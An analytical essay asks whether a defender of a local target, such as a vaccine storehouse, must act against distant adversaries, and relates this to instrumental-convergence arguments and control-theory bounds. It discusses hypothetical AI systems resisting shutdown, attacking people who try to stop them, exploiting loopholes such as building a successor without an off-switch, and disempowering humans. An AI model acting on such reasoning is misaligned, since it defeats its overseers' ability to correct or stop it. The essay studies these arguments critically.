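# Natural Disturbances, Adaptive Adversaries and Whether a Local Target Can Be Defended Locally

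## The question: protecting a local target from two kinds of disturbance

A system that keeps part of the world in a chosen state has to cope with whatever disturbs that state. For example, a refrigerated vaccine storehouse must stay between 2 and 8 °C. It has insulated walls, a thermostat, two compressors (it needs only one) and a generator with fuel for five days. Storms occasionally cut the mains power, but the longest cut in forty years of records lasted three days. If each compressor is out of order on one day in a hundred, and the faults are independent, both are out together on one day in ten thousand, or about once in twenty-seven years. With a third compressor, all three would be out together about once in 2,700 years.

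Now suppose someone wants the vaccines to spoil. He finds out how much fuel the tank holds and cuts the power line for six days. Or he disables both compressors in the same hour instead, so the calculation that assumed independent faults no longer applies. If the operators buy a bigger tank, he adds water to the fuel. If they put a guard on the tank, he tampers with the temperature sensor so that it reads 5 °C while the room warms up. Eventually the operators may think less about the tank and more about the man, including where he lives, who pays him and whether they could stop him before he reaches the fence.

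Military strategists have long asked whether a defender must end up thinking that way, and AI safety researchers have asked more recently. If even a system with a small, local goal has to go after distant threats to be reliable, then a capable AI with a modest task might have reason to gather power or resist being switched off. That would be one argument for instrumental convergence, the disputed claim that the same means, such as resources, power and survival, would be useful to agents with very different goals.

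A target region is the set of states, in a limited part of the world, that a system works to reach or keep. For the storehouse, it is the temperature band. A disturbance is any outside influence that pushes the system away from that region. A natural disturbance, such as the storm or the worn compressor, has a source that neither chooses its effects nor responds to the defence. An adaptive adversary is an agent that observes the defence and changes its method, target or effort to defeat it. Local absorption means keeping the target safe by means at or near it. Buffers, such as the fuel tank and the spare compressor, are reserves that absorb a disturbance. Hardening, such as posting the guard, makes an attack less likely to succeed. Going after the saboteur is source action.

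### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system in *The ground of optimization* (2020) fits the storehouse well. He defines it as a physical system that tends to move from anywhere in a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, into a smaller set, the target set, and that still tends to do so when something perturbs it on the way. Flint treats the system as a whole and does not look for an agent inside it, so in the storehouse the optimizing system is the compressor, thermostat, air and walls together.

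One of his examples is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess $x = 1$, measures the slope of the function $(x^2-2)^2$ at that point, takes a small step downhill and repeats. Flint points out that a person can overwrite the current guess while the program is running, and the next steps will bring it back toward the square root of two. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. In another example, a team of builders lives in a sealed chamber with materials, food and a blueprint. If an intruder takes down some walls at night, the builders put them up again in the morning, and the house still gets built.

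Every basin has an edge, which Flint calls the rim, and he says that a system pushed beyond its rim "dies". The square-root program's rim is closer than his description suggests. With his step size of 0.001, a first guess of 30 overshoots to about −78, then further the other way, and never comes back, although he writes that the first guess can be any number. A guess of −1 settles on minus the square root of two. A random memory error might or might not produce a number like 30, but somebody who has read the code can choose one on the first try.

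Flint measures robustness by how many dimensions of a system one can disturb without destroying its tendency, and by how large a disturbance it can withstand along each. He also notes that a cleverer system can gain robustness in some places and lose it in others. For example, a ball in a valley rolls to the bottom under gravity unless a barrier stops it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball down can lift it over the barrier. But the robot adds wires and memory cells to the system, and flipping a single bit in the wrong cell may stop the robot or even reverse its goal. A saboteur would look for these weak points, which weather hits only by accident, so a system can become less safe from a competent enemy even as it survives more disturbances.

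The definition suits defending a target less well than pursuing one. Flint requires the basin to be larger than the target set, partly to exclude things like a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does not return a molecule that escapes. A storehouse that cools itself back down from 12 °C therefore counts as an optimizing system, while a deep cellar that never warms up does not. The owner of the vaccines may well prefer the cellar, because the vaccines could be ruined before the storehouse cools back down. A defender needs to consider how far and for how long the state strays, as well as whether it returns.

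A deeper difficulty, which predates Flint's essay, is that calling a system robust is a claim about what it would have done under disturbances that never happened. The philosopher Matthew Tugby traces this problem through the "cybernetic" theory of goals, a twentieth-century view that explained goal-directedness by a system's behaviour. He finds it hard to state the required counterfactuals without counterexamples, circularity or triviality. We can at least consult records of past storms to decide which hypothetical storms to take seriously, but the list of possible sabotage depends on what the saboteur can think of.

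### Why learning matters

A reviewer commenting on Flint's essay objected that the definition is close to what mathematicians already call an attractor and omits an essential property of AI. The reviewer defined agency as optimization plus learning, so an agent can steer a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. Without learning, the reviewer argued, "optimization risk" would have to include pandemics, runaway global warming and even the collapse of the vacuum in a particle accelerator, all of which need quite different remedies.

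*Defining optimization*, a wiki page from researchers in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents and goals are), concedes much of this. It says that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and it allows simple attractors to count as optimizers, though its main interest is in agents.

The objection is decisive for the storehouse in one respect. Flint's scheme describes a perturbation by its direction and size, which is enough for a storm but not for a saboteur, whose next move depends on how his last one went. If he faces a storehouse he has never seen, he will find out which kind it is. A failed break-in teaches him which door not to try, whereas the next storm doesn't depend on what the last one damaged. Past outages are therefore good evidence about future ones, but past attacks are poorer evidence about future attacks and may even mislead, since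 a defence that has stopped one method gives the attacker a reason to drop it.

Along the same lines, the reviewer made the smaller point that the clause "despite perturbations" is redundant, because a system still inside its basin will return by definition. That is true, but the reasoning considers each push separately and lets the system recover in between. An adversary can choose when to push. A series of pushes, each harmless alone, may carry the system out of its basin if each comes before it has recovered from the last. Flint's builders can cope with an intruder who comes once. If he came every night and took down as many walls as they had put up that day, they would never finish the house, and repairing more diligently would not obviously be their best response.

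### From robustness to resisting shutdown

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the definition in a 2020 comment on the essay to sketch an argument for AI risk. He defined a task as an environment together with a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that target. It performs better the faster it reaches the target and the more perturbations it withstands, and it is more general the more kinds of task it can solve. He argued that as AI systems grow more general, people will give them more economically useful tasks. The systems will also become robust to more perturbations, which might include "we try to turn off the AI". We could then end up with a strong optimizing system for a task that nobody wanted done.

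Shah was right to hedge the middle step with "possibly", because the definition doesn't imply that a system robust along one dimension is robust along another. Flint's example is a self-driving car that can recover when somebody moves it to another spot on the road but not when somebody alters the memory that holds its code.

There is still reason to expect some spillover, because engineers want useful systems to survive crashes and power cuts, and an operator pulling the plug can look much like a power cut from inside the system. A watchdog program is not an agent, but if it restarts crashed services, it will also restart one that an administrator has killed, unless someone has configured it to distinguish the two cases.

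This kind of resistance is local, however. Restarting from a spare copy is a buffer, whereas stopping the administrator from reaching the switch would be source action. For that, a system has to represent the administrator as the cause of the interruption, foresee the next one and have some means of interfering with him. Shah's step makes the watchdog's behaviour plausible, but does not by itself make source action plausible.

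The last part of the sketch also depends on the system ending up with a target its makers did not want. Shah himself does not think this is the likely outcome. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he said there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI goals turn out catastrophically different from humanity's by default. His doubt about which target the system would have leaves open what a system would do to defend whatever target it has, including a harmless one like a temperature.

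### What separates a storm from a saboteur

"Natural" and "adversarial" are convenient labels, but they run together three properties that can come apart. Write the state of the storehouse at time $t$ as $x_t$, the defender's action as $u_t$ and the disturbance as $d_t$, so that

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t).$$

The disturbance $d_t$ is bounded if its size never exceeds a known maximum $D$. It is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time, so that, for example, this decade's outages come from the same distribution as last decade's. It is responsive if it depends on the defender's past actions or on the rule the defender follows.

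Each property matters to a different part of the defence. If the disturbance is bounded, the operators can use the bound to decide how big to make the tank. If it is stationary, they can estimate next year's needs from old records. If it is not responsive, they can make the tank's capacity public without weakening the defence. A disturbance that lacks one of these properties may still have the other two, as the following cases show.

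| Disturbance | Bounded? | Stationary? | Responsive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summer heat in a steady climate | Yes | Yes | No |
| An ageing compressor that fails more often each year | Yes, by the loss of that machine | No | No |
| River floods in a steady climate | No known maximum | Yes | No |
| Storms in a changing climate | No known maximum | No | No |
| A thief with a crowbar who tries every door each night | Yes | Yes, while the locks stay the same | Yes |
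| A lone saboteur with a fixed budget who learns from failure | Yes | No | Yes |
| A rich rival who always sends just enough force to win | No known maximum | Yes, while the defence stays the same | Yes |
| A hostile organisation that learns, recruits and raises money | No known maximum | No | Yes |

People may want to act on the source of a disturbance, malicious or not, wherever it might outgrow the buffers and somebody can reach its origin. A thief with a crowbar is an adversary, but a steel door stops him. The changing climate has no intentions, yet it can outgrow a flood wall built to last century's records, and people do propose acting at the source by cutting emissions.

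Some cases are hard to classify in the table. Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic evolve resistance to it, so the disturbance responds to the defence, but it is not an adaptive adversary because no bacterium observes anything or plans. It also matters whether the bound applies to each disturbance or to the total, because a saboteur who can do only a little damage per visit may come back indefinitely.

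### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in hand, the case for an expanding defender can be put as follows.

1. A system that robustly keeps its target region must handle adversaries as well as natural disturbances.
2. Adversaries adapt to the defence and escalate.
3. Local buffers and hardening eventually fail against escalation.
4. Source action then protects the target better than more local absorption would.
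5. So a robust defender takes source action.

Whether Premise 1 is true depends partly on what "robustly" means. On Flint's definition, every basin is finite and robustness comes in degrees, so a storehouse that survives any storm but no saboteur is still somewhat robust. If the word means "against everything", the premise is true by definition, and perhaps no real system is robust in that sense. Conceptual analysis and thought experiments can clarify this, but how often a system with a modest job meets an adversary is an empirical question.

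Premise 2 combines two claims, that attackers adapt and that they escalate. An attacker can adapt without escalating by putting the same effort into an easier method, or he can give up and look for an easier victim. Game models, in which attacker and defender each take the other into account when choosing, show when escalation would benefit the attacker, and the record of actual attackers shows how often it happens.

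Premise 3 depends on the word "eventually". If a week of protection takes fewer resources than a week of attack, and neither side has far more resources than the other, the buffers could outlast the attacker. Mathematical results about control under disturbance can establish what a buffer of a given size will absorb, under stated assumptions about the bound on the disturbance and what the adversary can see. Simulations and machine tests can measure how much worse a chosen attack is than random damage.

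Premise 4 is a comparison, so the failure of local defence is not enough to establish it. Source action may also fail, use more resources, strike the wrong party or make new enemies. Pre-emption is source action against an attack that the defender believes is imminent, while prevention targets a threat that the defender expects to grow later and so relies on a longer forecast. Besides local absorption and source action, a defender can deter the attacker by making an attack bring more loss than gain, hide or move the target, or negotiate. Game models that compare these options and the historical record are both relevant to the premise.

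Step 5 moves from what would protect the target to what the defender will do, which requires the extra assumption that nothing else constrains the defender. The storehouse operators want to keep the vaccines cold, but they also obey the law, have a limited budget and would rather not hurt anyone. A thermostat could not act on the saboteur even if nothing else would work. Laboratory experiments in which people or language models may strike first give some evidence of what decision-makers choose when they have that option. The conduct of real defenders gives more, although we can't observe what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

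## Thought experiments: must a determined defender expand?

The idea of instrumental convergence grew out of thought experiments in which a writer gives a very capable machine a harmless goal and asks what it would do next. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that such machines would tend to improve and protect themselves and gather resources, whatever their goal. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012.

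The thought experiments give a machine with a small goal two different reasons to expand. In some, nobody opposes the machine, and it takes over more and more of the world to become slightly more certain of success. In others, somebody may interfere, and the machine acts first. The two reasons are easy to confuse because either way the machine ends up controlling far more than its task seems to need. But only a machine that expects interference has a reason for source action, and an objection to endless checking may not apply to a machine with a real enemy.

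### Expansion without an enemy

Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but in the passage that Jason Crawford quotes in an essay for The Roots of Progress, the machine goes on testing and acquiring resources for more tests "so long as there were no alternative action with a higher expected utility". Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Since only the paperclips count toward this machine's utility, stopping has no advantage over checking again.

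Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, describes a machine whose goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. The machine would build fortresses around the button and store energy to maintain them. For any plan that keeps the button pressed with probability 0.999…, another reaches 0.9999… by using the energy of one more star. More generally, if every plan has a slightly better alternative that uses one more joule, the best plan uses every joule within reach.

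The fortress is a buffer, so this machine is using local absorption on an enormous scale. Bostrom argued that an agent that cared only about one small volume of space, such as its home planet, could still have reason to harvest resources from far beyond it, partly to build ever stronger defences. Because the materials for defences near the target come from elsewhere, a defender can overrun its surroundings without acting against the source of a threat.

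A mathematical model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares shows the same behaviour. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, explains that the model divides the universe into regions, and a single agent allocates resources among them at each time step. The agent is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and strictly prefers to do so if the resources would bring it more utility elsewhere. A storehouse controller that valued only its temperature band would be indifferent to everything outside the storehouse. But each region changes only according to its present state and what the agent does there, so the model has no opponent unless someone writes one into a region's rules.

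Costs change the picture considerably. Suppose that keeping the button pressed is worth \$1 million and that without safeguards it is sure to fail. Each safeguard costs \$10 and cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was. The $n$th safeguard is then worth, on average,

$$\$1{,}000{,}000 \times 9 \times 10^{-n}.$$

The fifth safeguard is worth \$90 and the sixth only \$9, so if each costs \$10, a machine that counts costs will stop at five, with a reliability of 99.999%. If safeguards were a thousand times cheaper, at one cent each, it would add only three more. It will keep adding them forever only if they cost nothing, which is roughly what the paperclip example assumes.

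### Expansion against someone who may interfere

Omohundro's best-known example is a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) reasons that the robot can play no more chess once somebody has switched it off or destroyed it. By its own values, letting that happen has "very, very low utility", so it will try hard to prevent it. In a version of the example from his company, Self-Aware Systems, if a person persists in trying to stop the robot, it will also develop "a subgoal of trying to stop you permanently".

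That is source action, and the person's persistence makes it attractive. Fending off one attempt may take less effort than stopping him for good, but if he comes back every day, the total effort of fending him off keeps growing while the effort of stopping him does not.

Most of the protection Omohundro describes takes other forms, however. He says that evolution and economic competition remove only the weaknesses that rivals are exploiting now, whereas a machine that improves itself would consider "not just threats that currently exist but all possible vulnerabilities", provided this did not take too many resources. The vulnerabilities he has in mind are in the machine's own reasoning, so removing them does not require preventive war. For example, an agent might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It would waste resources moving repeatedly between the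 three cities, and other agents could exploit it. The agent can fix this by correcting its preferences, which is a kind of hardening.

Omohundro also credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might deter attackers by committing itself to retaliate, even at a loss to itself, and letting others know. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) adds another defence, in which a machine copies itself and scatters the copies widely so that losing any one of them matters less. The copies act as buffers, and a system with copies in ten cities has less need to find out who destroyed the one in the eleventh. Copying can still be a form of expansion, since the chess robot breaks into other people's computers to do it. But Omohundro's "drive toward self-protection" gives a machine a reason for some defence, and he offers much less support for the claim that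 the best defence is to attack the source.

Bostrom wrote that an AI with a goal as harmless as calculating the digits of pi would in many situations have reason to gather unlimited resources and, if possible, to "eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system", which might include humans. But he made his detailed case for unlimited resources about a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rival. He said that strategic considerations complicate matters, in ways that people do not yet fully understand, when an agent cannot rule out other powerful agents. The argument for source action depends on this second case, which he left open.

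Two years before Bostrom's paper, Shulman (2010) took up part of that case in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. He considered AIs that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. A lower chance of winning also weakens the motive to fight, so he thought the likelihood of aggression depended mainly on what an AI could expect from cooperation compared with conflict. Game models of human–AI conflict state this comparison precisely.

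A recent restatement is closer to Omohundro. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a superintelligence would prefer more reliable plans to less reliable ones. It would therefore prefer plans in which other agents make few relevant decisions, and would want few or no rivals. Reliability matters for modest goals too, because any decision left to someone else is a chance for something to go wrong. But taking decisions away from people gives them a reason to resist, so the plan may no longer be the more reliable one. The argument about rivals also depends partly on a desire for unlimited resources, since the machine in the supplement has preferences that it can never fully satisfy, and a vaccine storehouse has no such preferences.

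### Crawford's objection and the reply

In The Roots of Progress, Crawford accepts that a machine can't fetch coffee if it is dead, but he denies that every plan for fetching coffee must therefore include personal security. The only thing he can see turning a harmless goal into dangerous power-seeking is "extreme optimization pressure". He argues that nobody needs a paperclip maker that checks its work forever, or a button-presser that improves its reliability from 99.999% to 99.9999%. He adds that nobody has an economic incentive to build one, because spending a star's resources on a button would have "spectacularly bad ROI" (return on investment). He expects useful machines to understand this.

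Crawford also considers a possible way round this, in which a machine that does not itself optimize very hard builds a helper that does, like the sorcerer's apprentice who delegated his chore to a magical servant and flooded the room. He calls this a thought experiment inside a thought experiment.

Crawford's objection works well against the paperclip maker and the button-presser because, as the arithmetic above shows, even a small cost is enough to stop them. It works less well when the defender faces a real enemy, because the gain from stopping him may not be tiny. If a saboteur has a 30% chance of ruining vaccines worth \$1 million, stopping him is worth up to \$300,000 to the owner, and an owner who wants an ordinary return on investment might pay that. To answer this case, Crawford would have to argue that such enemies are rare or can be dealt with more cheaply.

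A defender often has alternatives to expanding. Arbital warns against calling a strategy convergent merely because it would help, since it has to beat the alternatives. A \$20,000 plane ticket will get you to San Francisco, but so will a \$400 one. For the storehouse, the better option might be to call the police or set up a second site in another town. This is the comparison in Premise 4, and the chess robot's story leaves it out because the robot has no police to call and nobody to negotiate with.

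The longest reply to Crawford came from a commenter he thanks as "Zvi", almost certainly Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. Mowshowitz concedes that starting with a bounded goal and adding penalties for cost and side effects could work. Without a penalty, he thinks, the machine would behave like a student who checks his exam answers for the sixth time because there is still time left, or it might make 32,000 paperclips to be sure of 32 good ones.

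He doubts that the penalties would work, though. The machine might find a way to make money that the rules did not penalize, and then gathering power would pay for itself. In the button example, each safeguard would earn more than it cost, so the machine would have no reason to stop at five or at eight. Mowshowitz expects more capable systems to find more such loopholes. Crawford's rule that a machine should consider its return on investment doesn't help, because gathering power would bring a good return.

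The reply also considers other agents. Some developers might solve the problem while others did not, and the systems that sought power would then give everybody else a reason to seek it too. "If you intend to kill me to ensure you can fetch your boss' coffee," Mowshowitz writes, then the other party can't go on being a humble assistant. A machine that expands when it has no enemy can therefore make one. Suppose the button-presser takes a neighbour's power supply to become very slightly more reliable. The neighbour had no interest in the button, but now he wants to switch the machine off. The machine previously had only a tiny chance of failure, and it now faces a serious threat.

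By the same reasoning, the machine has a motive for restraint. If it can foresee the neighbour's reaction, it should weigh the risk of a feud against the benefit of a more reliable power supply, and an improvement from 99.999% to 99.9999% is hardly worth a feud. It may go ahead anyway if it expects to win easily, so whether it holds back depends on Shulman's comparison between cooperation and conflict.

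Crawford and Mowshowitz did not settle their disagreement. Crawford replied that harmful power-seeking was possible but that he did not expect it in normal use, and that he was asking whether a careful professional could use AI safely at all. Mowshowitz thought safe use being possible was far from enough, because people would also have to know how to do it, accept a large loss of performance and stop everyone else from using AI unsafely. They were partly talking about different things, since a single well-designed defender may have no need for source action until badly designed defenders around it create one.

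### Do hard tasks have to include adversaries?

A job harder than fetching coffee might require a more determined machine. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) consider tasks on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. They call a task hard if very few of the many possible sequences of actions succeed, if people can specify it only by its outcome, and if it presents novel and diverse obstacles. Working out a response to every obstacle in advance would take far too much computation, so it is more efficient to build a system that pursues the outcome and finds a way round each obstacle as it appears. They argue that a system that has overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another "in roughly the same reference class".

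Most of their obstacles don't involve enemies. A programmer needs a data structure that does not exist yet, or a researcher lacks a skill. Someone designing a fusion rocket tests the steel, finds it poor and renegotiates with the supplier or finds another. Only one sentence mentions adversaries, and it is about settings where other agents look for the strategies that the system has least experience with. So a task can be hard in their sense without anyone opposing it. A project of that size would probably meet opposition, but this is a fact about people and doesn't follow from the definition.

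It is less clear whether a person who wants to stop the project is the same kind of obstacle as bad steel. Both stand between the system and the outcome, and a system that can bargain with a supplier already has some grasp of what other people want and how they will react, which is much of what it would need for source action. But if the person who set the task tells the system to stop, the task itself has changed, and a system trained to understand this has no obstacle to overcome. As with Flint's self-driving car, a system that overcomes many obstacles won't necessarily overcome one of another kind, or even try to.

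Barnett and Gillen allow that developers can constrain such a system, but they expect that a system searching creatively for ways to reach an outcome will find loopholes. A rule against "recognizably people-killing actions" would hardly slow down a determined murderer. They think better constraints usually describe outcomes too. For example, a constraint might require the system to check whether a person would be upset by how it had communicated with him if he knew what the system knew.

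Barnett and Gillen introduce humans as adversaries later in their argument. They suppose that an AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal its makers did not intend. It would compete with people for resources, people could fight back, and it would therefore have "extremely strong incentives to disempower humans". It is less clear why an AI would compete if its goal were small and needed few resources. Barnett and Gillen answer that developers have too little control over training to ensure a bounded goal in a system capable of such ambitious work, and that its goal would probably have many components, some of them ambitious. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will build a very capable system with a modest goal, but it does not show that such a system would expand.

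### From useful to chosen

Even if acting against the saboteur would make the vaccines safer, Step 5 still needs a reason to think that the operators would do it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) identifies a similar gap in Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence, which moves from what would help an agent reach its goals to what the agent is likely to pursue. Thorstad splits the definition into two claims and adds a third, much stronger one that he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs. Each of the three has a counterpart in the storehouse example.

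| Thorstad's claim | What it asserts | Counterpart at the storehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Certain means would raise the chance of success for many goals in many situations | Stopping the saboteur would make the vaccines safer |
| Goal Pursuit | Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means | The operators would probably try to stop him |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | The operators would seize control of everyone who might ever become a saboteur |

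Thorstad illustrates the difference with money. It would help him achieve many of his goals, and he is happy to earn it by drawing a salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Source action also varies widely in scale. A guard who walks an intruder back to the gate acts on the source of the threat, and so does a government that puts a whole town under curfew, but someone can approve of the first without being any closer to approving of the second.

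An agent with only one goal has no such restraint. If disarming everyone nearby gives Bostrom's paperclip maker the best chance of making 32 good paperclips, it will disarm them. Thorstad argues that modern language models do not resemble the paperclip maker, because they understand a great deal about human morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

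This is thin evidence, and in The Roots of Progress Crawford dismisses the same kind of evidence when it points the other way. Researchers at Anthropic had used multiple-choice questions to measure how far language models expressed a desire for wealth, power and survival. Crawford replied that a model trained on human text might well express such preferences, but that this did not show it would secretly plan to satisfy them while pursuing another goal. By the same standard, a model's horror at a monstrous plan doesn't show what it would do in the middle of a long task.

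Barnett and Gillen's earlier argument about loopholes, a version of which appears on Arbital, also offers an answer to Thorstad. If developers forbid one kind of bad behaviour, the machine may choose the most similar behaviour that they forgot to forbid. For example, it might accept an off-switch on itself but build a successor without one. Thorstad accepts that some such errors are likely but denies that they would be large enough to cause a catastrophe, because the agent would have to care remarkably little about whether it disempowered humanity. Most people have imperfect values, but hardly any want to rule the world.

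That is a reasonable reply about catastrophe, but it doesn't settle the case of a modest defender. A system needs a much smaller flaw in its values to ignore one shutdown order than to disempower humanity. Even if Thorstad's argument is right, operators could still have a machine that they can't easily switch off.

He also examines the best-known attempt to prove that agents tend to avoid shutdown, a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In one of their examples, an agent can shut down for good or enter a room on the left or right, from which it can make further moves. Turner and colleagues show that, among the ways of reassigning the agent's rewards to these outcomes, at least as many favour entering a room with more options as favour shutting down. They conclude that agents generally tend to keep their options open.

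Thorstad doubts that counting reassignments reveals much about any real agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he came close to being one. He also proposes an alternative to shutdown called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because they see that Dreamland is much like shutdown, then the number of states doesn't determine where they go.

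The theorem fits the problem of a local defender poorly for two further reasons. First, the storehouse controller already has its goal, so it doesn't matter what would serve most other goals. Arbital makes a similar point about someone who treasures a particular oak tree and won't cut it down for timber, however many other goals that would serve. Second, shutdown in Turner's example is a state the agent can choose to enter. Nobody is trying to shut the agent down, so there is no source to act against.

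### A possible motive and a common one

*AI prediction case study 5* divides Omohundro's thesis into a weaker claim, that a generic AI design could end up with his drives, and a stronger claim, that it very likely would. The same distinction suits these stories about defenders. *AI prediction case study 5* finds strong evidence for the weaker claim in Omohundro's paper. One coherent story is enough to show that something is possible, and the story of the chess robot that attacks the person who keeps unplugging it is coherent. It is also a good counterexample to the belief that a machine would need malice, or a built-in fear of death, before it attacked anyone.

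The strength of the defender's motive, however, depends on numbers invented for the story. In the storehouse example, a 30% chance of sabotage made it worth up to \$300,000 to stop the saboteur. With a 1% chance, it would be worth only up to \$10,000, and a better lock might be the sensible purchase. We can't learn from the story which probability is realistic.

How common the motive is depends on which machines and situations we count. Arbital sketches one way to count, using short computer programs that could serve as descriptions of a goal. It calls a strategy convergent if the best available plans for at least 90% of these programs would use it. But the article judges this by whether "in an intuitive sense it sure looks like" 90%, and it offers no count. It presents the result as a claim about the space of possible designs, and explicitly not as a forecast of what any laboratory will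 build.

The same article makes an exception for agents that are penalized for side effects and have a goal they can satisfy with bounded effort, within a bounded region and time. Such an agent should acquire only the minimum it needs. With a suitable penalty, a storehouse that has to keep vaccines cold for ten years seems to qualify, at least if the only threats are storms and worn compressors. But if a saboteur always comes back stronger, the goal might take more than any fixed amount of effort. Whether it does depends on how much disturbance a finite buffer can absorb, which can be calculated.

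## Mathematical results: what local buffers can absorb

Suppose the storehouse has drifted away from its ideal temperature of 5 °C. Every hour the equipment removes a fifth of the deviation, so 0.8 of it remains, and then outside disturbances add or subtract up to 1 °C. If $x_t$ is the deviation after $t$ hours and $d_t$ is the new disturbance,

$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + d_t, \qquad |d_t| \le 1.$$

If the deviation is at most 5 °C now, then an hour later it is at most $0.8 \times 5 + 1 = 5$. The same holds for every later hour, so the deviation never exceeds 5 °C. In general, the limit is the largest possible disturbance divided by the fraction of the deviation that the equipment removes at each step. Here the limit is $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ °C.

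The proof uses only the size of the disturbances, so it holds whether they come from a heatwave or from a man with a heater who watches the thermometer and times each push to do the most harm. His pushes accumulate if he never lets the room recover, but a push of 1 °C shrinks to 0.8 °C after an hour and 0.64 °C after two, so hourly pushes of 1 °C add up to at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 °C.

He still gains by choosing the pushes within that limit. If a coin toss decided whether each disturbance was +1 or −1, the deviation would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 °C. A man who always pushes upwards raises the deviation from zero to 3.4 °C in five hours and to 4.95 °C in twenty-one. A defender who expects deliberate pushes therefore needs roughly three times the margin that would cover a typical random deviation. The vaccines can tolerate a deviation of only 3 °C, so this storehouse would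 not protect them against him. Equipment that removed a third of the deviation each hour, instead of a fifth, would lower the limit to 3 °C and keep the vaccines safe.

*Risk-Aware Stability, Ultimate Boundedness, and Positive Invariance* (2022) contains a version of this result for systems with many variables. Without the random part of the model, the limit is the same, except that the largest factor by which one step can stretch a deviation replaces 0.8. A system that starts outside the limit can also recover. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) describes a standard guarantee with two terms, one for the starting deviation, which fades with time, and one that grows with the bound on the disturbance.

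### When no controller can hold the target

Robust control engineers design controllers to handle every disturbance within a given bound. In *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025) asked instead how large the disturbances must be before no controller could hold the target. Their controller has access to the current state but not the next disturbance, and its corrections have a maximum size.

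The result is easiest to follow with a single variable. Let the target region extend a distance $X$ on either side of zero. The controller can correct by up to $U$ at each step, the disturbance can push by up to $W$, and a deviation left alone is multiplied by $\lambda$ at each step. As long as $\lambda X > U$, no controller can hold the target if

$$W > (1-\lambda)X + U \quad (\lambda < 1), \qquad W > \frac{U}{\lambda} \quad (\lambda \ge 1).$$

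If $\lambda$ is below 1, deviations shrink by themselves, and the defender can cope with larger disturbances by widening the target region or getting stronger equipment. With $\lambda = 0.8$, $X = 5$ and no controller, the threshold is 1, as in the storehouse.

If $\lambda$ is above 1, deviations grow by themselves, as in a chemical tank where warmth speeds up a reaction that gives off heat. The width of the target region then drops out of the formula. The controller's best strategy is to return the state to the centre after each push. A push of size $W$ grows to $\lambda W$, and the controller has to remove all of that before the next push. If $\lambda W$ is larger than $U$, the remaining deviation grows at every step. With $\lambda = 1.1$ and $U = 1$, pushes larger than about 0.91 will eventually drive the state out of the target region, and making the region ten times as wide would only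 delay this.

Flint's builders are close to the case where $\lambda = 1$, since damage to a wall neither heals nor spreads. If the intruder demolishes the house faster than they rebuild it, making it bigger only delays its destruction.

Trodden and colleagues also describe an obvious attack on an unstable system, in which an attacker who can see each correction cancels it with an equal and opposite push. Their threshold shows that the attacker needs less strength than this, because deviations in an unstable system also grow on their own.

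Defence is impossible against disturbances above these thresholds, but with several variables a smaller disturbance may defeat it. A particular controller may also do worse than the best one. Trodden and colleagues cite work in which arbitrarily small but carefully chosen disturbances forced a control scheme out of its permitted region.

A more serious limitation for the storehouse is that the mathematics assumes the controller knows the temperature and the equipment keeps its strength. It accounts for an attacker who pushes the temperature, but not for one who tampers with the sensor or damages the compressor. A guarantee against every disturbance within a bound therefore covers an intelligent attacker only if the model includes everything the attacker can tamper with.

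### A bound that grows

Premise 3 of the argument for an expanding defender was that local defences eventually fail against escalation. Let the largest disturbance start at 1 and grow by 5% a step, while 0.8 of each deviation still carries over. An attacker who starts from zero and pushes as hard as he can in one direction produces a deviation after $t$ steps of

$$4\,(1.05^t - 0.8^t).$$

The second term soon fades, and the first grows without limit. After a hundred steps, the deviation is about 526.

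| Margin around the target | First step at which the attacker exceeds it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 19 |
| 20 | 33 |
| 40 | 48 |

Once the margin is fairly large, each doubling adds only about fourteen more steps. Faster correction doesn't solve the problem either. Even if the equipment immediately erased every old deviation, the newest push would still have size $1.05^t$, which eventually exceeds any fixed margin.

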